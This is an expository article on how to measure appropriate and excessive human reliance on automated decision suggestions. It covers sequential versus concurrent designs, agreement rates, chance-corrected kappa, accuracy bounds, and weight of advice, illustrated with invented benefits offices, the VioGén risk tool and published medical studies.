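# Measuring Appropriate and Excessive Reliance on Decision Suggestions

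## What a measure of reliance has to capture

Reliance on a decision suggestion is a person's use of a recommended decision, a proposed figure or a drafted text when that person, not the system that produced it, must answer for the result. Psychologists first studied reliance with human advisers, and engineers with automated machinery. It now arises wherever an official signs a decision that software has proposed. A measure of reliance has to capture how much the suggestion contributed to the decision and whether that contribution was warranted.

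Suppose a case system in a benefits office processes an application and displays a suggestion, "grant" or "refuse". A reviewer, the official responsible for the case, sees the suggestion and enters a final decision. If both are "refuse", the record looks the same whether the reviewer worked through the evidence and would have refused anyway, was inclined to grant until the suggestion changed her mind, or signed without opening the application.

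A measure of reliance also needs her initial judgment, meaning what she decides, or would decide, before seeing the suggestion. If she would have refused anyway, the suggestion did not change the outcome, even though the two entries match. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Under what influence* that agreement, and even a count of changed minds, is not enough to show how a system affects people's decisions. They applied a wider set of measures to four medical studies with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and systems agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the systems' influence on decision quality varied considerably between the studies.

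### Judging before or after the suggestion appears

Researchers usually obtain the initial judgment by asking for it. Their standard design, the judge-advisor system, comes from research on human advice. The person deciding, called the "judge", first decides alone, then sees a suggestion from the "advisor", then makes a final decision. In the experiment reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants classified hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive, rated their confidence, saw a classifier's prediction, and could then revise their answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the same three steps for a yes-or-no prediction about a person based on a profile, and adds a check that participants have read the system's explanation.

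The alternative is concurrent presentation, in which the reviewer sees the suggestion from the start and decides once. This is simpler to run, but Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that a single supported decision doesn't show whether the reviewer relied on the suggestion or would have reached the same result without it. If a reviewer enters "refuse" after seeing "refuse", only a "grant" recorded before she saw the suggestion would show that it changed her decision.

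The sequential design also has a drawback, because the order of the steps affects the behaviour under study. *First Impressions* (2026) compared placements of AI-written summaries of user reviews. People agreed with a summary more when it came first, and often made no revision when it came after the user reviews. Casework is very different, but an official who has already committed to an answer could plausibly want to defend it too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) notes that workplace software may display recommendations before users have formed a judgment. For an office that works this way, a sequential experiment probably understates how much suggestions sway the staff.

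Asking for a provisional decision first may not lengthen the task. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) compared radiology sessions in which the AI's inferences were available from the start with sessions in which the radiologist first made a provisional decision. To their surprise, the sessions with a provisional decision took no longer. One study of medical images cannot establish whether the same is true for benefit claims.

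### Reliance, trust and rubber-stamping

Reliance is a behaviour, the observable use of a suggestion in the final decision, whereas trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on systems to save time, reduce workload or avoid risk. For example, a reviewer with many cases waiting may follow a suggestion she doubts.

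Asking officials how much they trust the system is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they do. In the hotel-review experiment, one group saw only the classifier's prediction, while another also saw which words had influenced it. Their average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. But when participants had first been wrong and the classifier was right, the group without explanations took the correct advice 29.6% of the time and the group with explanations 38.9%. The trust ratings did not reflect this difference, although it is only at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

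Overreliance means following suggestions more than is warranted, and underreliance means following them less than is warranted. Because "warranted" is hard to define, most researchers use an operational definition in which a person over-relies by accepting a wrong suggestion and under-relies by rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, calls this approach "outcome-graded". It contrasts this with a "strategy-graded" approach, which judges reliance by who was expected to do better, a distinction it takes from Fok and Weld. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and a system is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure and follows the system has chosen sensibly, but outcome grading marks the choice as inappropriate reliance on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. A single accepted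 error is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer. A large share of accepted errors is stronger evidence, particularly if someone reading the file could have seen them.

Rubber-stamping here means sign-off that does not depend on the reviewer's own examination of the case, whether or not the outcome is correct. A hypothetical test is to replace the application with one of opposite merits, keep the suggestion the same, and see whether the reviewer still signs. If she would sign whatever the file contained, she is rubber-stamping.

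Ibrahim and colleagues come close to this idea. They searched 1,339 entries in a public database of reported AI incidents for cases where people relied on a system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". This standard concerns how people work, so a reviewer can fail it even if all her decisions are right. But a collection of incidents will miss unchecked sign-offs that happened to be correct, and in an office with a good system, most unchecked sign-offs could be correct.

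### Three benefits offices

Outcomes can be a poor guide to how much examination took place, as an invented example shows. Three benefits offices each decide 1,000 grant-or-refuse cases using the same system. In each office, the reviewer's initial judgment and the system's suggestion are both right in 760 cases. Only the suggestion is right in 140, only the reviewer is right in 60, and both are wrong in 40. In each office, then, the reviewer alone would get 820 cases right and the system alone would get 900.

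The offices differ only in what reviewers do after they disagree with the suggestion. In every office, reviewers who initially agree with it keep their answer, so the 760 stay right and the 40 stay wrong. Office A's reviewers switch to the suggestion in 126 of the 140 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 12 of the 60 where it was wrong and they were right. Office B's reviewers always switch. Office C's reviewers switch in 97 of the 140 and 41 of the 60.

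| | Cases | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 760 | 760 stay right | 760 stay right | 760 stay right |
| Only the suggestion right | 140 | 126 switch, now right | 140 switch, now right | 97 switch, now right |
| Only the reviewer right | 60 | 12 switch, now wrong | 60 switch, now wrong | 41 switch, now wrong |
| Both wrong at first | 40 | 40 stay wrong | 40 stay wrong | 40 stay wrong |
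| Right final decisions | 1,000 | 934 | 900 | 876 |
| Final accuracy | | 93.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Office A's total is the sum of 760 shared successes, 126 useful switches and 48 cases (60 − 12) in which a reviewer rightly held firm. For Office C, the same three counts are 760, 97 and 19.

Office B would have produced the same 1,000 decisions without reviewers. Its staff may be rubber-stamping the suggestions, but 900 of the decisions are correct, and an auditor who looked only at outcomes would rank Office B above Office C. Office C's reviewers sometimes overrule the system, but they don't always judge well when to do so. They reject the suggestion in 43 cases where it is right and abandon their own correct judgment in 41 cases where it is wrong.

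The counts also don't prove that Office B's staff never look at the files. They may read each application, know that the system is right more often than they are, and defer to it on purpose. They might still have rejected an absurd suggestion if one had come up.

Careful review can also let errors through. Suppose Office A's reviewers studied all 40 of the cases in which they and the system were both wrong. For example, an outdated income record might have misled both the reviewer and the system, so the reviewer signed a wrong decision after an hour of careful work. This is bad for the claimant, but the reviewer did not rubber-stamp the decision. Better income records would help, while telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the system might do little.

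### Eight patterns and three ways of naming them

The reviewer's initial judgment, the system's suggestion and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. When there are only two possible answers, the reviewer and the system initially agreed if both were right or both were wrong, and disagreed if only one was right. With more possible answers, correctness alone doesn't always show whether they agreed, because both can be wrong about the size of a payment, for example, and still disagree.

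Researchers label these patterns differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies and sorted the labels into three views. Ten studies take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

| Initial judgment | Suggestion | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
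| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
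| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional view leaves out the first column. It classifies cases only by whether the suggestion and the final decision were right, so an agency can apply it to ordinary records once someone has established the correct answers. Under this view, the 760 cases in which everyone was right from the start count as appropriate reliance, as do cases in which the suggestion led a reviewer to correct a mistake. The same 40 cases count as over-reliance in each of the three offices, although the reviewers would have made the same error without a suggestion.

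Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the appropriateness view, object to this. If reviewer and system agree from the start, you cannot tell from the final decision which of the two the reviewer relied on. They also see an ethical difference between a competent person whom an adviser talks into an error and a person who could not have solved the case alone. So they leave out the four patterns that begin with agreement and build two measures from the four that begin with disagreement. Relative AI reliance covers reviewers who start out wrong and receive a correct suggestion, and relative self-reliance covers those who start out right and receive a wrong one. Excluding initial agreement leaves 200 cases out of 1,000 in the three offices.

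The narrower count makes sense if the aim is to learn how suggestions affect people. But an agency employs reviewers partly to stop wrong suggestions from reaching claimants, and they didn't stop the 40 shared errors. It would be odd to leave those cases out of an audit because the reviewers were already wrong. Suggestions may also influence reviewers who already agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less, so a reviewer may stop checking once a suggestion confirms her first impression.

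*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) develops the dominance view on four medical case studies. The view concerns the power that a technology exerts over its user, and it separates a harmful side, automation bias, from a helpful one, algorithm appreciation. It names all eight patterns, including the agreed ones. Its vocabulary needs care, because "beneficial over-reliance" describes a reviewer who was wrong, took a correct suggestion and ended up right, which is what one would want her to do. "Over-reliance" there seems to mean only that the suggestion prevailed over the initial judgment, not that the reliance was excessive.

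Writers who use the same label can mean different things by it. Passi and colleagues credit Schemmer and colleagues with correct AI reliance, but their own definition also includes reviewers who were right before the suggestion arrived. In the three offices, one definition covers 140 cases and the other 900. Raees and Papangelis count any accepted wrong suggestion as over-reliance in their table of the traditional view, but the formula in their appendix covers only cases where the advice changed a correct initial judgment to a wrong one. Anyone comparing two published over-reliance figures should first check which cases each one includes.

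All eight patterns assume that somebody knows the right answer, but for a benefit claim it may emerge only on appeal, if at all. They also assume that the reviewer has made up her mind at the first step, whereas a real official can write to the claimant and ask for a missing payslip. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that advice makes people less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice is wrong, and that paying them for accuracy did not restore this willingness to its level without advice. A suggestion could therefore lead an official to decide a claim when waiting was justified, and no row of the table would show it.

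The studies behind these labels are also a narrow set. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept only peer-reviewed experiments that objectively measured whether reliance was appropriate, which excluded work that counted only agreement or switching. Of the remaining 22, 20 used the sequential design and 4 the concurrent one, with some using both. Twenty relied on novices, mostly crowd workers, who judged things like hotel reviews, bird photographs and loan applications, and about half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. Few followed participants long enough to see their reliance change. The definitions carry over to a benefits office more safely than the percentages do, because a claims officer knows the rules, sees suggestions from the same system week after week, and may never have to commit to a judgment before seeing a suggestion.

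## Agreement rate, and why high agreement is not in itself overreliance

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the suggestion, and the override rate is the share that don't. An office can compute both from its ordinary case records, because neither requires the reviewer's initial judgment or the right answer. In Office A, reviewers agree with the suggestion from the start in 800 of 1,000 cases and switch to it in another 138, so the agreement rate is 93.8% and the override rate is 6.2%. Office C's reviewers also switch 138 times, so its rates are the same. Office B's agreement rate is 100%.

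Researchers often measure reliance by the agreement rate, but Ibrahim and colleagues call this an approximation because it also counts people who would have made the same decision without the suggestion.

### From 94% agreement to a charge of rubber-stamping

Suppose a newspaper learns that officers at some agency accept 94% of a system's suggestions, and concludes that they are rubber-stamping. Spelled out, the argument runs:

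1. Officers accept 94% of the suggestions.
2. Officers who examined every case for themselves would disagree with the system in clearly more than 6% of cases.
3. So in some cases officers enter the suggestion in place of the decision they would have reached alone.
4. Officers who do this have not examined the case.
5. So the officers are rubber-stamping.

The records show only the 94% acceptance rate. How often careful officers would disagree with the system depends on how good both are, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure that. Following a suggestion is also weak evidence that an officer didn't examine the case. Office A's reviewers gave up their initial judgment 138 times and were right to do so 126 times. They would have struggled to choose so well without looking at the files.

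Spanish police use VioGén to score the risk facing victims of gender-based violence on a five-level scale, and the score determines each victim's police protection. Eticas, in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases and concludes from this that they are leaving the decision to an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch, in *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study. Officials later gave a similar figure to The New York Times, whose report appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

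Some of that agreement comes from the way VioGén works. The officer fills in a questionnaire, marking 35 risk indicators as present or not present, and the system calculates its score from those answers, so the score already contains the officer's own reading of the case. Officers can raise the score by hand, but neither Eticas nor AlgorithmWatch mentions that they can lower it. If they can't, an officer who thinks a score is too high will still be recorded as agreeing. Office rules can have a similar effect. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for, and according to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile.

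The outcomes are more troubling than the 95% agreement rate. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, 14% of the women the system scored as low risk later reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had scored negligible or low. Somebody probably should have raised some of the scores, and Eticas may be right that officers defer too much. To show that they do, we would need to know how officers would have scored the cases without the system, or whether those 55 files contained warning signs that an attentive officer would have acted on.

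### How often two independent judges agree

How much agreement should one expect if the reviewer never sees the suggestion? Let *a* be the probability that the reviewer is right and *b* the probability that the system is right. Suppose their errors are independent, so that knowing whether one of them is right about a case tells you nothing about the other. Both are then right with probability *a* × *b*, and both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*). When there are only two possible answers, two judges who are both wrong have given the same answer. So:

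expected agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this formula as a baseline for comparing people with image classifiers, and notes that two accurate observers will agree on many trials by chance alone. If an agency's officers and its system are each right 97% of the time, the formula gives an expected agreement of 94.2%, so the officers could produce the newspaper's figure without ever seeing a suggestion.

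In the three benefits offices, the reviewers alone are right 82% of the time and the system 90%. If their errors were independent, they would agree in 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.738 + 0.018, or 75.6%, of cases. The reviewers' initial judgments match the system's suggestion in 80% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 760 and both are wrong in 40, compared with the 738 and 18 expected under independence. Their errors are correlated, as one would expect if some claims are harder than others for both the reviewers and the system.

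A reviewer who is right in 820 cases and a system that is right in 900 must disagree in at least 80, because only the system is right in at least that many. Without any influence from the suggestions, they can therefore agree in at most 92% of cases. Offices A and C have agreement rates of 93.8%, which proves that the suggestions changed at least 18 decisions in each. The true number is 138. The newspaper would therefore be correct that officers in these offices don't simply enter their own judgments. But it could only know this from the reviewers' unaided accuracy on the same cases, which few agencies measure, and it still wouldn't know whether the officers had read the files.

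When there are more than two possible answers, as with a five-level risk score or the amount of a payment, two judges can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula overstates how often their answers will match.

### Correcting agreement for chance

A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses how far observed agreement exceeds expected agreement, as a share of the most by which it could exceed it:

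kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the two judges agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. For the initial judgments in the three offices, kappa is (0.80 − 0.756) ÷ (1 − 0.756), or about 0.18. Geirhos and colleagues use the name "error consistency" for this version of kappa, which calculates expected agreement from the two judges' accuracies.

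Much of the evidence on how much human and machine errors overlap concerns images. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image classifiers on the same images. People tended to misclassify the same images as each other, but in two of the three experiments the overlap between people and classifiers was close to zero. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for newer vision models, reports overlap values between 0.15 and 0.45. The invented offices are near the bottom of that range. A real benefits office might well be higher, since the reviewer and the system work from the same application and its mistakes affect both.

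An office that doesn't know the right answers can still compute kappa, by taking expected agreement from how often the reviewer and the system each say "grant". The result then depends heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose observed agreement is 93.8% and the reviewer and the system each grant half of all claims. Expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.88. If each instead grants 95% of claims, expected agreement rises to 90.5% and kappa falls to 0.35, although reviewers override just as often. Comparisons of kappa between a benefit that the office nearly always grants and one that it often refuses therefore reflect the difference in grant rates as well as how reviewers behave.

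Kappa doesn't indicate good review either. With expected agreement again calculated from the accuracies, kappa for the final decisions is about 0.59 in Office A and 0.69 in Office C. Both offices agree with the system 93.8% of the time, but Office C has the higher kappa because its lower accuracy reduces the agreement expected by chance. Kappa also can't separate influence from shared judgment, since the initial kappa of 0.18 arose before anyone had seen a suggestion. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the confidence interval in Cohen's original paper was wrong and that publications still use it. They simulate independent judges instead.

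### When agreement exceeds the system's accuracy

We can learn little about how reviewers work from their agreement rate, but if it exceeds the system's accuracy, they must have accepted some errors. The system is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases (90%), and Office A's reviewers accepted 938 of its suggestions (93.8%). Therefore, at least 38 of the accepted suggestions were wrong, or 3.8% of all cases.

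The exact share of cases in which reviewers accepted an error is agreement minus the suggestions' accuracy, plus the share in which reviewers overrode a correct suggestion. Office A overrode 14 correct suggestions, so it accepted 38 + 14 = 52 errors. Office C overrode 43 and accepted 81. The minimum of 38 would be the true number only if reviewers had overridden no correct suggestions.

Some researchers define overreliance as agreeing with suggestions more often than the suggestions are correct. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, apply this definition to a whole workload rather than a single decision. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) observes that nobody has established a normative acceptance rate and lists this test alongside two others. One is whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones, and the other is whether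 they abandon correct judgments for wrong suggestions more often than they abandon wrong judgments for correct ones. All three benefits offices over-rely by the agreement test, but none does by either of the others.

Calling Office A overreliant seems harsh when its decisions are more accurate than either the system's suggestions or the reviewers' unaided decisions. Of the 52 wrong suggestions its reviewers accepted, 40 were in cases they would have got wrong anyway. These counts don't show that the suggestions caused the errors, or that anyone neglected a file.

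Agreement below the system's accuracy does not show that reviewers are catching its errors either. If the reviewers had kept their initial judgments throughout, agreement would have been 80%, well below the system's 90% accuracy, and the 40 shared errors would still have reached claimants. The calculation also requires the system's accuracy on the cases the office actually decided. If the 90% came from a supplier's test and the true figure for this office's claims were 95%, agreement of 93.8% would not prove that reviewers had accepted any wrong suggestions.

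### How much one agreement rate leaves open

Schoeffer and colleagues, most of them at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, worked out which levels of final accuracy are possible at each agreement rate. They assume two possible answers and a system that is right more than half the time. The reasoning starts from what the system would achieve alone. Overriding a wrong suggestion adds a right decision, and overriding a correct one removes a right decision, so:

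final accuracy = system accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

with each term as a share of all cases. Office A and Office C both override 62 suggestions. In Office A, 48 of these overrides are correct and 14 wrong, which gives 900 + 48 − 14 = 934 right decisions. In Office C only 19 are correct and 43 wrong, which gives 876. The offices differ by 5.8 percentage points in accuracy, and the agreement rate shows none of it. If all 62 overrides had been correct, accuracy would have been 96.2%, and if all had been wrong, 83.8%. Agreement of 93.8% with this system is compatible with anything in between.

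Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate what happens when reviewers can't tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Overriding 62 cases at random would, on average, fix about 6 wrong suggestions and reverse about 56 correct ones, leaving accuracy at 85.0%. Office C is more accurate than this, so its reviewers have some ability to spot bad suggestions. But overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and only 31% of Office C's are. Office B, which never overrides, is 2.4 points more accurate. A manager who took Office C's higher override rate as a sign of more careful review would therefore favor the less accurate office.

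Reviewers cannot improve on a good system if they override it too often. With 90% accuracy, only 100 of the 1,000 suggestions are wrong, so reviewers who override more than 200 must overturn more correct suggestions than wrong ones, however skilled they are. In general, final accuracy falls below the system's whenever the agreement rate is lower than twice the system's accuracy minus 100%, which here is 80%. If an agency required its staff to override one suggestion in four, their decisions would be less accurate than the system's alone.

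Making 90% agreement the target would also be a mistake. Perfect decisions require agreement to equal the system's accuracy, since reviewers would accept the 900 correct suggestions and reject the 100 wrong ones. But reviewers could also reach 90% by accepting every wrong suggestion and rejecting 100 correct ones, which would leave their own accuracy at 80%. Schoeffer and colleagues found a milder case in data from an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. When participants had to decide alone before seeing the suggestion, their agreement moved closer to the system's accuracy of 59.1%, but their final decisions became less accurate.

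Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score that separates how well people rely on a system from how much they rely on it. The score runs from 0, for the lowest decision accuracy possible at a given agreement rate, to 1, for the highest. When agreement exceeds the system's accuracy, the score equals the share of overrides that are correct, which is 0.77 for Office A and 0.31 for Office C. They recommend the score for comparing studies that use different systems, but this is doubtful because a less accurate system can raise the score without any better judgment from its users. In that same range, someone who overrides at random scores 0.1 with a 90% accurate system and 0.3 with a 70% accurate one.

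The framework has been applied to an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the system was right about 67.4% of the time. One group of participants agreed with it in 85.9% of cases, so they must have accepted wrong suggestions in at least 18.5% of cases. The reconstructed figure is higher, at 28.5%, because participants also overrode many correct suggestions. Their final accuracy was 61.5%, below the system's own. High agreement did accompany poor use of the suggestions here, but showing this required both the system's accuracy and the participants' final accuracy.

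Small samples can mislead in the other direction. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who accepts seven of ten suggestions at random, when seven are correct, has an 18.3% chance of being more accurate than the system. With 100 suggestions, a 60% accurate system and 95% agreement, the chance is 31.4%. A supervisor who checks a handful of overrides and finds that most were justified has learned little, especially if the system is mediocre.

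The framework is limited for casework because it does not account for the initial judgment and treats wrongly refusing a claim as equally bad as wrongly granting one. Schoeffer and colleagues offer a variant that penalises accepting a wrong suggestion more than overriding a correct one, but that is a different distinction, and it may matter little to a family left without income by either mistake.

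### Similar agreement, different influence

Campagner and colleagues had clinicians' initial judgments in all four of their medical studies, so they could compare agreement with how much the systems changed people's decisions. Their "influence index" is the chance-corrected agreement between the final decisions and the suggestions, minus the chance-corrected agreement between the initial judgments and the suggestions. If the system in the benefits offices suggests "grant" for half of all claims, and agreement is corrected using kappa, the index is 0.28 for both Office A and Office C and 0.40 for Office B. The index measures how far decisions moved towards the system's suggestions, whether or not the changes improved them.

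The studies covered endoscopy videos, spinal X-rays, heart tracings (ECG) and MRI scans of knees.

| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| System accuracy | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Share of agreed decisions that were wrong | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| Share of all decisions that changed to match the system | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
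| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI studies have almost the same agreement rate, but about a quarter of the matches in the X-ray study (19 out of 72) came from clinicians who changed their minds, compared with about one in 25 in the MRI study. The radiologists reading MRI scans mostly agreed with the system because they had already reached the same answer, and they often rejected its answer when it was right and they were wrong. Campagner and colleagues suggest making these radiologists more aware of what the system can do, although someone who saw only their 71% agreement rate might worry that they were deferring too much.

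In the ECG study, by contrast, agreement exceeded the system's accuracy by nine points, so at least 9% of all decisions were accepted errors. The actual share was about 21% (27% of 79%). The endoscopy study had slightly higher agreement but a more accurate system, and about 9% of its decisions were accepted errors.

These comparisons rest on uneven data. The X-ray study had seven orthopaedists and twelve images. The four groups add up to 314 clinicians, but Campagner and colleagues report a total of 330. The overall index for MRI is 0.00, which is puzzling because every subgroup in their breakdown has a positive value, between 0.03 and 0.18. The system probably had some influence on the radiologists, though less than the X-ray system had on the orthopaedists.

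## Weight of advice for numerical judgments

An agreement rate works poorly when the suggestion is a number. Suppose an officer judges that a claimant needs 20 hours of home care a month, the system's draft then proposes 30, and she settles on 28. The records would show an override, although she went most of the way to the draft. Weight of advice expresses her movement as a fraction of the initial gap:

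weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (suggestion − initial judgment)

If someone first estimates 20, receives advice of 30 and then answers 28, her weight of advice is (28 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20), or 0.8. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 20, 0.5 if she had moved to 25, and 1 if she had moved to 30. The measure comes from research on human advisers. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, credit the formula to Harvey and Fischer (1997) and Yaniv (2004).

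A person can end up close to the suggestion without giving it much weight. A second officer might have judged 28 hours from the start and kept that figure after seeing the draft. Both officers finish two hours below the draft, but the second has a weight of 0.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants predicted apartment prices with help from a statistical model. At first, the researchers measured only the distance between a participant's final prediction and the model's, which doesn't show whether the participant moved toward the model or started near it. For the third experiment, they recruited 1,000 new participants and asked for a price both before and after showing the model's prediction. The weight participants gave to the model's prediction did not differ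 significantly between a two-input model whose formula they could see and an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. Relabelling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

In their pilot for that experiment, participants predicted an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their own, and went on to the next apartment. Those who could see the model's simple formula soon began making initial predictions closer to the model's, probably because they had learned that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. To keep the model from influencing initial predictions, the researchers changed the design and collected all twelve before mentioning it.

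An officer who has used a system for months may have learned its habits in the same way. She might once have said 20 hours but now write 26 before opening a draft that suggests 30. If she then moves to 28, her weight of advice is (28 − 26) ÷ (30 − 26), or 0.5. The system's full influence on her figure, measured from 20, is still (28 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20), or 0.8.

### How far people usually move

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 32% when the researchers' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. This description was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture had no detectable effect.

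The three percentages may be too high. One check suggested that studies finding low weights are missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowers the percentages to 29%, 36% and 41%, although another check found no significant bias within the three groups. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the low and neutral descriptions differed. Its results section reports a significant difference (p = 0.037), but its discussion says they did not differ.

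When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a rating for a service provider. A judgment about hours of care is probably closer to the uncertain questions, so an agency that took 39% as normal might mistake normal reliance for excessive reliance.

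"Low", "neutral" and "high" describe what participants heard about the adviser, not how accurate the advice was. Bailey and colleagues could establish accuracy for only 35% of the effect sizes. They treat 50% as the rational weight because averaging two imperfect estimates reduces error, but 50% is the best weight only if the two estimates are about equally accurate. For most of the studies they pooled, we can't tell whether people took too little advice or too much.

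### Small gaps, overshoots and slips

Weight of advice is undefined when the initial judgment equals the suggestion, because the denominator, the difference between the two, is zero. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues excluded such cases, so their average covers only cases in which the participant's initial judgment differed from the model's. In a benefits office, the same rule would exclude every case in which the draft matched the officer's own figure, including any in which she then stopped checking.

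Small gaps between the first estimate and the draft can also distort the average. If an officer writes 29 hours, sees a draft of 30 and ends at 32, her weight is 3. Averaged with nine other cases that each have a weight of 0.5, this gives 0.75. If she had ended at 27 instead, her weight would have been −2 and the average 0.25. A five-hour difference in one case therefore determines whether she seems cautious or seems to rely heavily on the drafts.

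Researchers often truncate such values, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, but this introduces its own error. Suppose an officer ignores the drafts, but her second figure is two hours higher or lower than her first, equally often. When the draft is ten hours from her first figure, her weights are 0.2 and −0.2, which correctly average 0. After truncation they average 0.1. When the draft is only two hours away, her weights are 1 and −1, and the truncated average is 0.5, so an analyst would conclude that she moves halfway towards drafts she ignores. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that truncation biases results towards finding that people take advice, but they think the problem is usually small because most revised estimates fall between the initial judgment and the advice.

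Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use a version of the formula with absolute distances, which has a related flaw. An officer who drops from 20 hours to 18 after seeing a draft of 30 gets a weight of 0.2, the same as one who rises to 22. The measure counts the drop as reliance, even though the officer may have reacted against the suggestion.

The effect of these choices depends on the data. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts, for example, how many applications a municipal grant programme will receive. Participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and forecast again. The recommendation was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers recalculated the average weights with and without truncation, and with minimum gaps ranging from anything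 above zero to ten units. No average changed by more than 0.03. The changes could easily be larger in an office where most drafts are within an hour or two of the officer's own figure.

Weight of advice also counts corrections that the officer would have made anyway as influence from the suggestion. Suppose she meant to write 28 hours but added up the tasks wrongly and wrote 20. She sees a draft of 30, rechecks her sum, finds the slip and enters 28. Her weight is 0.8, as in the opening example, even if she would have found the slip without the draft. An experimenter can allow for this by asking some participants to take a second look without a suggestion. Liu and Sinchaisri had no such group, and they caution that the improvement between their participants' first and final forecasts does not establish an effect of advice.

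Weight of advice adds no information for grant-or-refuse decisions. A reviewer who initially disagrees with the suggestion can only keep her answer (0) or change it (1), so the average equals the switch rate.

### Keeping, adopting and compromising

An average weight of 0.5 could come from an office where ten officers each move their figure halfway to the draft's, or from one where five never change their figure and five always copy the draft. A manager who took 0.5 as a sign of moderate caution would be wrong about every officer in the second office. If the drafts start to contain a serious error, the first office will pass on about half of the error in every case, while the second will pass on all of it in half the cases.

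According to Soll and Larrick (2009), people revising an estimate after receiving advice mainly use two strategies: choosing either their own figure or the advisor's, or averaging the two. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, report the frequencies from Soll and Larrick's four experiments. Participants chose one figure in close to 50% of cases, averaged in about 20%, and settled somewhere else between the two in more than 30%.

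*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues in 2026, covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the dominant response, and people fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. Compromise was less prominent in Soll and Larrick's experiments, but averaging and other compromises together still made up about half of the cases. The studies in the meta-analysis varied a great deal, and in some of them people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

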